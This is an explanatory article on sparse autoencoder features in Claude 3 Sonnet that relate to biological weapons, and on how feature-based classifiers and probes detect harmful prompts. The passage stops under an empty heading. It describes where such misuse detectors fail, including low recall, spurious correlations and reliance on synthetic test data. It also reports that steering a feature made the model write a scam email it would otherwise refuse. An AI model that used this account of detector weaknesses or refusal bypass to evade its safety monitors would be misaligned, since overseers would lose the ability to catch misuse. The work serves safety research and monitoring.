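# Biological-weapons features found by sparse autoencoders in Claude models

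## How features are extracted from a model and how a detector is judged

In May 2024 Anthropic reported finding millions of internal patterns, which it calls features, in Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized language model at the time. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of text, and one responds to text about developing biological weapons. Companies that run chatbots want to catch requests for help with such weapons, and the numbers inside the model may reveal these requests even when the model would answer them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) hoped that help with these weapons could one day "reliably be detected and stopped", but added that nothing in their work showed any feature to be useful for safety.

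### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Claude is a transformer, a stack of layers that update these vectors in turn. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. Each token has a running vector that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any point in the stack, it is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

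The individual numbers in the vector mean very little, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers' weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Neurons, the units inside a layer, look more promising, but a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text.

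The usual explanation is superposition. A space with 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If each concept gets a direction and only a few concepts are present at any moment, they interfere little with one another, and the network can store many more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this when the concepts are rare enough in their training data. On this view, an activation vector is a weighted sum of a few directions, and the interpreter has to recover the directions from such sums. When there are more directions than dimensions, this is possible only because few directions are in use at once.

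### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network that does this job approximately. It trains on activations collected from the language model, which itself stays unchanged. The first layer, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the activation vector for one token, wᵢ and bᵢ are the learned weights and bias of feature i, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Most features therefore come out at exactly zero on most tokens. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector:

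x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, and c is a learned constant vector. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with total feature activity, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

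An invented example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and the SAE has five features. One stands for disease, with direction (1, 0, 0), and one for weapons, with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8); both directions have length 1. For the activation vector (3.1, 1.2, 1.5), the encoder gives disease a value of 3, weapons a value of 2 and the other features zero. Taking c as zero, the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 1.2, 1.6). The squared error is 0.02. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5, for a total of 0.52. Dropping the weapons feature would lower the penalty by 0.2 but raise the error to 3.7. Three features lying along the three axes could rebuild the vector exactly, but their penalty would be 0.58, so the two-feature reconstruction still has the lower total.

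The length ‖dᵢ‖ is in the penalty to close a loophole. Without it, the SAE could shrink every fᵢ, stretch every dᵢ to compensate, and escape the charge while rebuilding exactly the same vector. The 2023 work closed the loophole by forcing every direction to have length 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) replaced that rule with the weighted penalty, which the team thought its most important change to the training method, and suggested 5 as a reasonable default for λ. (That figure makes sense only with Anthropic's way of scaling the activations.)

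The training loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction and does not measure meaning. People or other language models name the features afterwards by looking at the text on which each one is active. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is only a proxy for finding features a person can interpret, and that they have no ground truth to check against. The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, a known side effect in which the SAE systematically underestimates how active a feature is.

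### The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is smaller than the layers of neurons, so training took less compute, and the researchers expected the middle of the model to hold more abstract concepts. The features an SAE learns form its dictionary, and each feature is named by its dictionary and a number. For example, 34M/31164353 is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the largest dictionary.

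| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Alive (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A feature is called dead if it was never active across a sample of ten million tokens. Many features in the largest dictionary are dead, so it has considerably fewer active features than the number in its name.

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features miss up to 35% of it. Most of the features also don't closely match any single neuron. When Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of the 1M dictionary's features with every neuron in the preceding layers, 82% of the features had no neuron whose activity correlated with theirs above 0.3.

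One limit on a detector is that the dictionary may lack a feature for a concept the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the 34M dictionary. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends closely on how often it appears in text. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, they estimate that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live features. A narrow technical topic may well be too rare to get its own feature, but several broader features can still identify it in combination, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

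The other limit is the autoencoder's training text, which resembled the general text on which Claude first trained and included no dialogue in the chatbot's "Human:" and "Assistant:" format. A misuse detector has to work on that kind of dialogue. Templeton and colleagues consider the limitation superficial, and some evidence supports them, since features learned from text alone also responded to pictures of the same things. But a few cases of transfer do not establish how reliably a given feature works on chat requests.

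### Probes and feature-based classifiers

There is an older and simpler way to get a signal out of a model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear classifiers on the activations of each layer of an image-recognition network and compared them to thermometers, since they take a reading without altering the thing they measure. For a misuse detector, a developer collects prompts, labels each one harmful or harmless, records the activations, and fits a weight for every dimension:

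p = σ(v · x + a)

The weights v and the constant a come from training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The system flags the prompt if p exceeds a chosen threshold. This is ordinary logistic regression, and the resulting classifier is a linear probe.

Probes add little to the cost of running a model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the model already computes its activations, so the only added cost is running the probe, whereas checking every exchange with a second model of similar ability could double the total cost. Their work on detecting requests for cyberattacks informed probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models.

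Training a probe requires a labeled dataset built for the one concept it is to detect, while training an SAE requires no labels. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once and yields millions of directions. Templeton and colleagues could usually find a relevant direction with one or a few well-chosen prompts, and they could also come across concepts that nobody had thought to look for. When they built crude probes from the same handful of examples, they could not interpret the resulting directions. They did not treat this as evidence against probes in general, which is sensible because a developer worried about weapons would gather far more examples.

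To combine the two methods, researchers run the SAE on each prompt and fit the same logistic regression to the feature activations f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, instead of the raw activations. The result is a feature-based classifier. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) compared this kind of classifier with probes on harmful biology prompts.

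A prompt has many tokens, each with its own feature values, but the classifier takes a single list of numbers, so some rule has to reduce each feature's values to one. One option is to use only the last token's values. Another is max-pooling, which takes the highest value each feature reaches anywhere in the prompt. If a weapons feature has values of 0, 2, 0.4 and 0 over four tokens, max-pooling gives 2 and the last-token rule gives 0.

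SAE features might make concepts easier for a linear classifier to separate, even though they add no information. An SAE computes its features from the raw activations, and the features lack whatever it fails to reconstruct. Alain and Bengio point out that later layers of a network likewise hold no more information about the input than earlier ones, but a simple classifier does better on them because the useful part is easier to separate. Features also make the classifier easier to interpret. Each weight belongs to a feature, and a person can read the text that activates that feature, whereas a weight on a single dimension of the residual stream has no clear meaning.

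### Measuring a detector

A detector can go wrong by flagging a harmless prompt (a false positive) or by passing a harmful one (a false negative). Three ratios describe how often:

- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
- Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
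- The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: false positives / (false positives + true negatives).

Precision and recall can also differ for a single feature. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade how well the text that activated four straightforward features matched their descriptions. Strong activations matched well and weak ones less so, which is evidence about something like precision. The researchers had more trouble measuring recall, or how reliably a feature is active on all the text that fits its description. That is a problem for a weapons detector, because a feature with low recall would miss relevant text.

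All three ratios depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful prompts but also causes more false alarms. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the ROC AUC. This area equals the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.0.

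This number does not reflect how rare harmful prompts are. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates the problem with an example of 20 cases. With ten positives and ten negatives, a classifier with 60% recall and a 40% false positive rate has a precision of 0.6. Precision drops to 0.33 at the same recall and false positive rate when there are five positives and fifteen negatives.

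Real traffic is far more lopsided than that. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000,000 prompts are harmful, and that a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 90 harmful prompts but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to only about 8%. For at least half of the flags to be right, the detector could raise no more than roughly one false alarm per 11,000 harmless prompts.

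Computer security has had this problem for decades. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considers a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of data packets, a good rate by the field's standards. The detector would raise more than 440,000 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher also criticizes research test sets for containing far too many attacks (40% in one case), which makes detectors look much more precise than they would be in use.

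Developers can account for the imbalance when they set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because they want the detector almost never to flag ordinary users. They give a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack only a twenty-fifth of the weight of one on ordinary traffic. Developers of a biology detector would likewise have to choose how heavily to count false alarms on questions from students and doctors.

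A detector with low precision can still be useful, because a flag need not lead straight to a refusal or a human reviewer. Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage system in which a probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the doubtful ones. It made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. In the example above, a second stage would have to check about 10,000 of the million prompts, which is manageable, but it could not catch the ten harmful prompts that the first stage missed.

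## The biological-weapons features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The biological-weapons feature that Anthropic highlighted in May 2024 is 34M/25499719, from the largest of the three dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues label it "Developing biological weapons" in their main text and "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons" in an appendix.

The appendix label fits the evidence better. The researchers print five fragments from the 20 texts that activate the feature most strongly, all from public datasets. The fragments discuss the threat of biological weapons, including why attackers might choose them and how many disease-causing agents could be used as weapons. None contains instructions or a request for help.

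The two labels matter because a feature for a topic does not detect intent. If 34M/25499719 is active whenever people discuss the threat, a history student, a journalist and a public-health official would all activate it. Someone who wanted help with a weapon might not, if they asked a laboratory question without mentioning weapons.

Such features might be active on actual instances of a danger as well as on discussion of it. Templeton and colleagues have a feature for security vulnerabilities that is active both on abstract discussion of vulnerabilities and on code that contains one. They therefore hope that an autoencoder trained on discussions of a danger will also catch specific instances of it. They call this observation very preliminary and report no test of it on biology. Even if it held there, a feature active on both would not distinguish instances from discussion.

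### The related features

The appendix lists features that may matter for safety, grouped by subject. Fourteen come under weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks, and about nine of those concern biological agents. The table gives these nine with shortened descriptions, plus a last row from the group on dangerous or criminal behavior.

| Feature | Description |
|---|---|
| 1M/814830 | Discussion of biological weapons or warfare |
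| 34M/25499719 | Discussion of the threat of biological weapons |
| 34M/18446190 | Biological weapons and viruses |
| 34M/30909808 | Biological weapons, bioterrorism and warfare agents |
| 34M/17089207 | Terrorist use of biological and chemical weapons |
| 34M/16424715 | Modifying viruses to be more transmissible or virulent |
| 34M/13801823 | Modifying viruses to be more transmissible or deadly |
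| 34M/11239388 | Accidental release or deliberate misuse of biological agents |
| 34M/24325130 | Smallpox |
| 34M/25358058 | Terrorists, rogue groups or states acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |

Some of these descriptions are almost the same, most obviously the two about modifying viruses. Anthropic's researchers report on their Transformer Circuits Thread that an SAE contains clusters of features that seem to represent similar concepts but are active in different contexts. Two features with matching descriptions may therefore each respond to text that the other misses, and the descriptions do not show which text activates which feature.

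Only one of the biological entries comes from the 1M dictionary, and none comes from the 4M. One possible reason is feature splitting, in which a single feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower features with similar directions in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary, two in the 4M and eleven in the 34M. Larger dictionaries also have features for concepts that smaller ones lack. For example, the 4M and 34M dictionaries have a group of earthquake features, but the researchers found nothing related among the nearest features in the 1M.

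*Scaling Monosemanticity* does not trace how the biological-weapons features change between the 1M and 34M dictionaries, so 34M/25499719 could be one of several features that 1M/814830 split into, or it could be new. The closest subject the paper maps is immunology, with separate clusters of features for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, and techniques such as vaccines.

Splitting a broad feature into narrower ones would lower the recall of any single feature. For example, if a broad feature is active on 90 of 100 relevant prompts, and eight narrower features in a larger dictionary divide those 90 among them, the best of the eight might catch 25. Monitoring only that one would reduce recall from 90% to 25%, even though the eight together still cover all 90 prompts. Monitoring all eight would restore the recall, but their false alarms would add up. If each is active on 0.5% of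 harmless prompts, together they could flag as many as 4%. This is a reason to train a classifier on many features instead of picking one by its label.

A related fault, called feature absorption, can keep a seemingly general feature from activating on some of the text it should cover. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics feature that stays inactive on algebra text because a narrower algebra feature is active instead. A general biological-weapons feature could likewise stay inactive on text about smallpox if a narrower smallpox feature were active instead.

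*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post by a researcher who had also trained SAEs, examined whether features recur across dictionaries. It took the 22 features in the appendix that come from the 1M dictionary and looked for 34M features with similar descriptions. Seven had a match, including the biological-weapons feature (1M/814830, paired with 34M/18446190). The researcher concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features, and worried that the random starting point of training might determine whether a given feature appears. A commenter replied that the appendix is not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that the 34M dictionary contained counterparts for at least some of the missing features. The objection is reasonable, since absence from a short list is weak evidence of absence from a dictionary with about 12 million live features.

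### How the researchers found and labeled them

There were too many features to read through, so Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with prompts. They gave the model a sentence about the concept they wanted to find and looked at which features were most active on particular tokens. Often these were features for punctuation, syntax or a specific word. To filter these out, they used several prompts on the same concept and kept only the features active on all of them. They often added contrasting prompts and dropped any feature that was also active on those. In some cases, Claude models wrote the prompts.

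The researchers also looked at the neighbors of features they already knew. Automatic labels let them quickly see what each candidate was about. Claude also wrote most of the appendix descriptions, and people wrote the rest. The researchers do not say which search method led them to the biological features.

A search like this cannot show that no features were missed. It also depends on the features' labels, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. The paper estimates from Anthropic's own graph for the Golden Gate Bridge feature that the name fits only the very strong activations, which are less than 10% of the total. In the median case, the text was unrelated to the bridge.

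Templeton and colleagues do not expect very weak activations to mean much, and they point out that the strongest ones affect the model's behavior most. That is a reasonable defense of the name as a description of what the feature does in the model. Using the feature as a detector still requires a threshold, though, and *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a high threshold avoids false positives but allows false negatives.

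### Specificity and sensitivity

The graph comes from a test in which Claude 3 Opus graded four straightforward features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The test measured what the researchers call specificity, which is close to precision. Opus graded about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0, for text unrelated to the feature's description, to 3, for text the description fits cleanly. Templeton and colleagues warn that these four features do not represent the whole dictionary. They also graded randomly chosen features, which were more specific than neurons on average, but they report no grades for the biological features.

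Even high grades would not have shown that the features could detect misuse. A newspaper article on the history of germ warfare would earn a 3 because the topic is clearly present, but a misuse detector should not flag it.

Sensitivity, which is close to recall, is harder to measure because it requires text that matches the feature's description but was not chosen with the feature in mind. The description may also be broader than what the feature represents. Templeton and colleagues made only one basic check, using the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This is about the easiest case to test, because the bridge is a famous landmark with a fixed name.

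Tian and colleagues tested features without relying on descriptions of them. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They tried this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using an SAE with about a million features. Most of the features did well. But of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

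Flaws in the passages do not seem to explain the failures. Human judges reviewed 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of passages that did activate their feature.

Two other results suggest that features in the 34M dictionary may have low sensitivity. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. In a comparison of seven SAE designs, the plain ReLU design, the kind Anthropic used for Claude 3 Sonnet, had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma and was among the lowest on another small model. However, the models are very different in size, so these numbers don't provide a sensitivity figure for Claude.

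The test also left out features with fewer than 15 usable examples in two million tokens, and features for biological weapons could well be that rare. Because the new passages imitate the old ones, the test measures recall only on text of the same kind. A feature whose strongest examples are public discussions of a threat could get a perfect score and still fail to activate on a request phrased as a laboratory question.

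A concept may also have no feature, like the missing London boroughs. To find how common a concept has to be to get a feature, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 single-word concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and compared how often each word appeared in text with whether it had a feature. A concept had a 50% chance of having one when it appeared roughly once in every N tokens, where N is the number of live features. For the 34M dictionary, that is about once in 12 million tokens.

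Smallpox is evidently common enough in the autoencoder's training data for the autoencoder to learn the concept, but the specialist terms likely in a technical request may not be. Adding more biology text to that data is one possible remedy.

### Steering and refusals

The researchers steered the model to test whether it uses a feature, because the text that activates a feature cannot show this. They fixed one feature at a chosen value on every token, left unchanged the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and ran the remaining layers. They usually had to go beyond the feature's normal range to get an interesting result, and typically tried values up to ten times its observed maximum. At around a hundred times the maximum, the output usually became nonsense.

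Several safety-relevant features passed this test. When the scam-email feature (34M/15460472) was set to ten times its maximum activation, Claude wrote a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write. Templeton and colleagues say in general terms that their safety-relevant features, including those for dangerous or criminal information, influence the model's output. Within the dangerous or criminal group, however, they report steering only with the scam-email feature and one for developing methamphetamine, not with any biological feature. The paper therefore reports no experiment showing that the biological features affect what Claude writes about biological weapons. A detector could work without this causal link, because it only needs the feature to be active on the right prompts.

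The researchers also tried steering with their crude probes. They computed each steering direction by taking one or two examples that involve a concept and one or two that do not, then subtracting the average activations of the second group from those of the first. They compared this method with feature steering on seven concepts. Both methods worked for gender bias and agreement, but only feature steering worked for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and developing methamphetamine. None of the seven concepts concerns biological weapons.

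The comparison favors features by design, because the researchers included only concepts for which steering with the feature had already succeeded.

The evidence on refusals comes from a drug request. Asked how to synthesize methamphetamine, Claude 3 Sonnet starts its answer with "I cannot". To see which features push it toward "cannot", Templeton and colleagues used attribution, which estimates how much the output would change if a feature were switched off:

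attributionᵢ = fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · g)

As before, fᵢ(x) is the feature's activity and dᵢ is its direction. The vector g is the gradient of the model's preference for "cannot" over a baseline, so a small change to the activations would raise that preference fastest in the direction of g. The feature with the highest attribution was a general harm feature, active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

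If requests about biological weapons work the same way, general harm features may matter more to the refusal than any of the features in the table. One prompt about a drug is not enough to tell, but it suggests that a detector should monitor general harm features as well as biological ones.

Templeton and colleagues wanted to learn which features must be active or inactive for Claude to give advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether suppressing some of them could give high assurance that it won't, but they leave these questions open. They warn that a feature's effects may differ from what its activating text suggests, and that some findings might change if the SAE had split concepts differently, though they had seen no evidence of either problem. They call the features "plausibly useful for safety" but state that their work does not show that any of them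 is useful for this purpose.

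## Anthropic's test of features against raw activations

In October 2024, five months after the Claude 3 Sonnet features appeared, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained feature-based classifiers and linear probes and compared how well they separated harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. The researchers ask readers to treat their short note like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". It gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences in performance could be chance.

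A developer has other ways to prevent harmful answers, such as training the model to refuse or giving it standing instructions in a system prompt. The team hopes that classifiers will fail on different prompts than these methods do. If refusal training and a classifier each miss 10% of harmful prompts, 1% get past both when the failures are independent, but 10% do when both fail on the same prompts. The note does not test how often the failures overlap.

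The linear probe is the only conventional method in this comparison. Developers can also screen prompts with a separate classifier model that processes the text itself, but the team did not test one. The results therefore help show which inputs a probe should use, but not whether a probe is the best kind of detector.

### How the comparison worked

All the training prompts were synthetic. The team tested the classifiers on six sets of prompts kept out of training, five of them synthetic and numbered, and one called "human". The first synthetic set resembled the training prompts. The third was a copy of the second, translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols.

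The experiments used two language models, a small one with 18 layers and Claude 3 Sonnet. For Sonnet, the team trained a dictionary of about a million features on data that included extra biology text. This was not one of the three dictionaries from May 2024, so the experiment did not test feature 34M/25499719 or the other biological features Templeton and colleagues listed.

Both kinds of classifier took their input from the residual stream at the middle layer. Both were logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights, because a classifier with a million inputs could otherwise fit its training prompts through chance patterns. The penalties differed:

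features: minimize E + α Σᵢ |vᵢ|

raw activations: minimize E + α Σᵢ vᵢ²

E measures the classifier's errors on the training prompts, vᵢ is the weight on input i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first formula has an L1 penalty, the kind that keeps an SAE's features sparse, and the second has an L2 penalty. Suppose two inputs always have equal values and their weights must add up to 2. Under L2, the penalty is 4 if all the weight is on one input and 2 if it is split evenly, so training favors the even split. Under L1, the penalty is 2 either way, and any input that reduces E by less than it adds to the penalty gets a weight of exactly zero. L1 therefore tends to leave a shorter list of features for a person to examine.

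The team chose the α that worked best on the first synthetic set. The Sonnet experiment did not include that set, so the team used the second one instead.

### Accuracy on synthetic, human and translated prompts

On the synthetic sets, max-pooled features did about as well as raw activations on the small model, or perhaps slightly better, and they did best on Sonnet. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the gain as "a minor improvement".

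On the "human" set, by contrast, classifiers that used only the last token did better than max-pooled ones on the small model, and raw activations did slightly better than features on Sonnet. If people wrote those prompts, as the name suggests, this set is the closest of the six to what a deployed detector would receive.

The feature-based classifier had its clearest lead over the probe on the translated and encoded prompts, with a ROC AUC of 0.96 against 0.90. This means the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one more than twice as often. The gap was smaller on the second synthetic set, from which the team made the translations. These figures come from a dictionary trained on what the team called a "90% bio mix", and the team did not name the language model in the note.

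In one example, a biology student asked about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The probe classified the question differently depending on whether the student wrote it in full or in text-message shorthand. The feature-based classifier correctly labeled both versions harmless. Bricken and colleagues take such results as evidence that features may generalize better to unfamiliar formats. The size of the gap makes this interpretation reasonable, but the evidence comes from a single test set.

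The note reports no precision or recall at a fixed threshold, and ROC AUC does not determine either. For example, a classifier that scores 4% of harmless prompts above every harmful one and the rest below every harmful one has a ROC AUC of 0.96. So does a classifier that scores 96% of harmful prompts above every harmless one and the rest below every harmless one. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches no harmful prompts and the second catches 96% of them.

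Real classifiers usually fall between these extremes. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, a ROC AUC of 0.96 would mean about 56% recall at a 1% false positive rate, and 0.90 would mean about 30%. The features' lead would then mean much higher recall, though precision would still be very low wherever harmful prompts are rare.

### Three choices that changed the result

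The researchers first had to choose whether to mark the turns of a conversation with "Human:" and "Assistant:" tags. They found that the tags had to appear in all of the language model's training data, the SAE's training data and the classifier's prompts, or in none of them. Adding the tags to the prompts improved the feature-based classifiers, and consistency also mattered for the raw-activation probes. Templeton and colleagues had trained their dictionaries without dialogue in this format and considered the limitation superficial, but the mismatch made classifiers measurably worse.

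The second choice was to oversample biology, giving the SAE far more text on the topic than it would normally get. Anthropic had reported a month earlier that even the 34M dictionary did not contain many features specific to biological weapons. The researchers feared that covering every concept in a layer could take more computing power than training the language model itself, so they tried to steer the SAE toward biology.

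The features changed as the researchers had hoped. Before the addition, the most relevant ones concerned materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. Afterwards, the most important feature for predicting that a prompt was harmful concerned modifying pathogens, and another important one concerned dispersing viral particles.

Oversampling also made the classifiers more accurate on every test set except the "human" one. The extra biology text was synthetic, so the SAE may have adapted to the style of synthetic prompts as well as their subject. The extra text also weakens one of the main arguments for SAEs, that a developer can train one without labels and then use it for any concept. If good results on biology require a dictionary built around biology, a developer may need to train another dictionary for each new danger.

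The third choice was how to combine the tokens of a prompt. Max-pooling allowed features to beat raw activations on all the synthetic sets. The team also max-pooled the raw activations, taking the highest value of each dimension. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) consider max-pooled raw activations a weak baseline in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*.

Bricken and colleagues are not sure why the last token worked better on the "human" set. One possibility they raise is that max-pooling led to overfitting, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt (around 10,000 instead of 100, for example). With more features, the classifier can more easily find some that match the labels in synthetic data but don't help on other data.

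The last-token rule also discards the feature values on earlier tokens, and max-pooling discards the order of the tokens and how often a feature was active. The researchers suggest that a rule that learns to weight each token according to context might improve both kinds of classifier.

### The part the features leave out

When features did worse than raw activations, the cause might have been information that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The researchers could test this because the missing part is easy to compute. It is the residual, the difference between the original activation vector and the SAE's reconstruction:

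r = x − x̂

The residual r differs from the residual stream, which is the vector x itself. They first trained a separate logistic regression on r, with an L2 penalty, to estimate the probability that each prompt was harmful. They then added that probability to the feature activations as one more input and trained the usual L1 classifier. In a Sonnet experiment with the last-token rule, this closed the gap with raw activations.

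Surprisingly, the residual alone did about as well as the features or the raw activations. If the features had captured everything relevant to harm, the residual should have been nearly useless.

Bricken and colleagues did not investigate further, but they suggest that shrinkage, the SAE's tendency to underestimate how active a feature is, could explain this result. For example, a single feature might have a direction d of length 1 and a true strength of 2 on some token. With λ at 0.4, the SAE's loss for an activity of f is (2 − f)² + 0.4f, which is smallest when f is 1.8. The reconstruction is therefore 0.2 too low, which leaves 0.2 × d in the residual. On tokens without the concept, the residual contains nothing along d. A classifier can give this small difference a large weight and separate tokens with the concept from those without it as well as it could with the full value.

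On this explanation, the residual works because it contains faint copies of the features. It may instead contain information about harm for which the dictionary has no features. Faint copies would be harmless duplicates, but missing concepts would mean that someone who examined the features would overlook part of what makes a prompt harmful. In either case, adding the residual makes the classifier harder to interpret, because one of its inputs is then a probability that nobody can trace to readable features.

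### A flaw that the features exposed

Examining the classifier helped the researchers check the data. They looked at the prompts that activated its most influential features. In classifiers trained on the synthetic data, one feature that was active on instructions for formatting academic writing often had a large negative weight, which pushed the score toward "harmless". Such instructions have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

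The feature was active in 10–15% of the examples in each of the first three synthetic sets, and most of those examples were harmless. The classifier had therefore learned a pattern that was real in its training data but spurious for detecting harm.

To see how much the classifier depended on this pattern, the team set the feature to zero and retrained. Performance fell on the first three synthetic sets but not on the fourth and fifth, and the effect on the "human" set was neutral. A classifier could therefore gain accuracy on three test sets from a pattern that did not help on the "human" prompts, so scores on those sets probably overstate how well the classifiers detect harm.

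This also makes the result on translated prompts harder to interpret, because the translated set is one of the three. A feature that stays active across languages helps a classifier whether it represents a dangerous topic or a formatting instruction. Some of the features' advantage on translated prompts could therefore come from preserving the flaw across languages more reliably than raw activations do. A comparison on translated prompts without the flaw would show whether this is the case, but the note does not include one.

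The researchers confirmed that the flaw made both kinds of classifier easy to mislead. A developer who had trained only the raw-activation probe would have had the same problem but fewer ways to notice it. Bricken and colleagues think features are particularly well suited to finding spurious correlations in labeled text. They think the next best option is probably examining individual neurons, which are harder to interpret. Word counts are easy to understand but miss abstract patterns.

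### Decision trees

Even with an L1 penalty, a logistic regression may add up contributions from many features, which makes any one decision hard to follow. A decision tree is simpler because it checks one input at a time, using each result to choose the next, until it reaches a label. The researchers trained trees on both features and raw activations, and chose a depth of five because it worked best on the first synthetic set. A tree of that depth has at most 31 checks, and any one prompt goes through at most five of them.

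The decision trees had a lower ROC AUC than logistic regression. Among the trees, those trained on features did better than those trained on raw activations. The team expected this if each feature represents one concept, because a tree splits the data on a single number at each step, and a single dimension of the raw activations predicts little on its own.

The note shows an example decision tree of depth two that uses only three features, all on topics related to dangerous pathogens. The thresholds are close to zero, so each check effectively tests whether the feature was active at all. A reviewer could follow every decision such a tree makes and see its limits, since checks on topics alone do not reveal intent. The researchers suggest using trees when ease of understanding matters more than performance.

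### The researchers' verdict

Bricken and colleagues conclude that features have advantages over raw activations in a few scenarios but add significant complexity. A developer has to train an SAE with the right tags and enough text on the topic before training the classifier. Running the finished classifier can be less demanding, because this kind of SAE computes each feature separately, which lets the developer skip features with zero weight. The researchers call raw activations "a strong baseline" and say they may be the better choice when performance matters more than the specific benefits of features.

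## Later tests and the detectors Anthropic went on to build

In the October 2024 comparison, max-pooled features did slightly better than raw activations, but the comparison covered only one topic. Kantamneni and colleagues tested for the same advantage on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and SAEs that Google had released for it.

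The researchers tested whether features would help a developer who already has the usual methods. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of classifier on raw activations, chose the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its ROC AUC on separate test data. They then repeated this with feature-based classifiers added to the candidates. A feature-based classifier did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

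The researchers had expected features to help most when training data were scarce, lopsided or mislabeled, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful inputs is less likely to learn noise. On average, features did not meaningfully help in any of these conditions.

### Why max-pooling favors features

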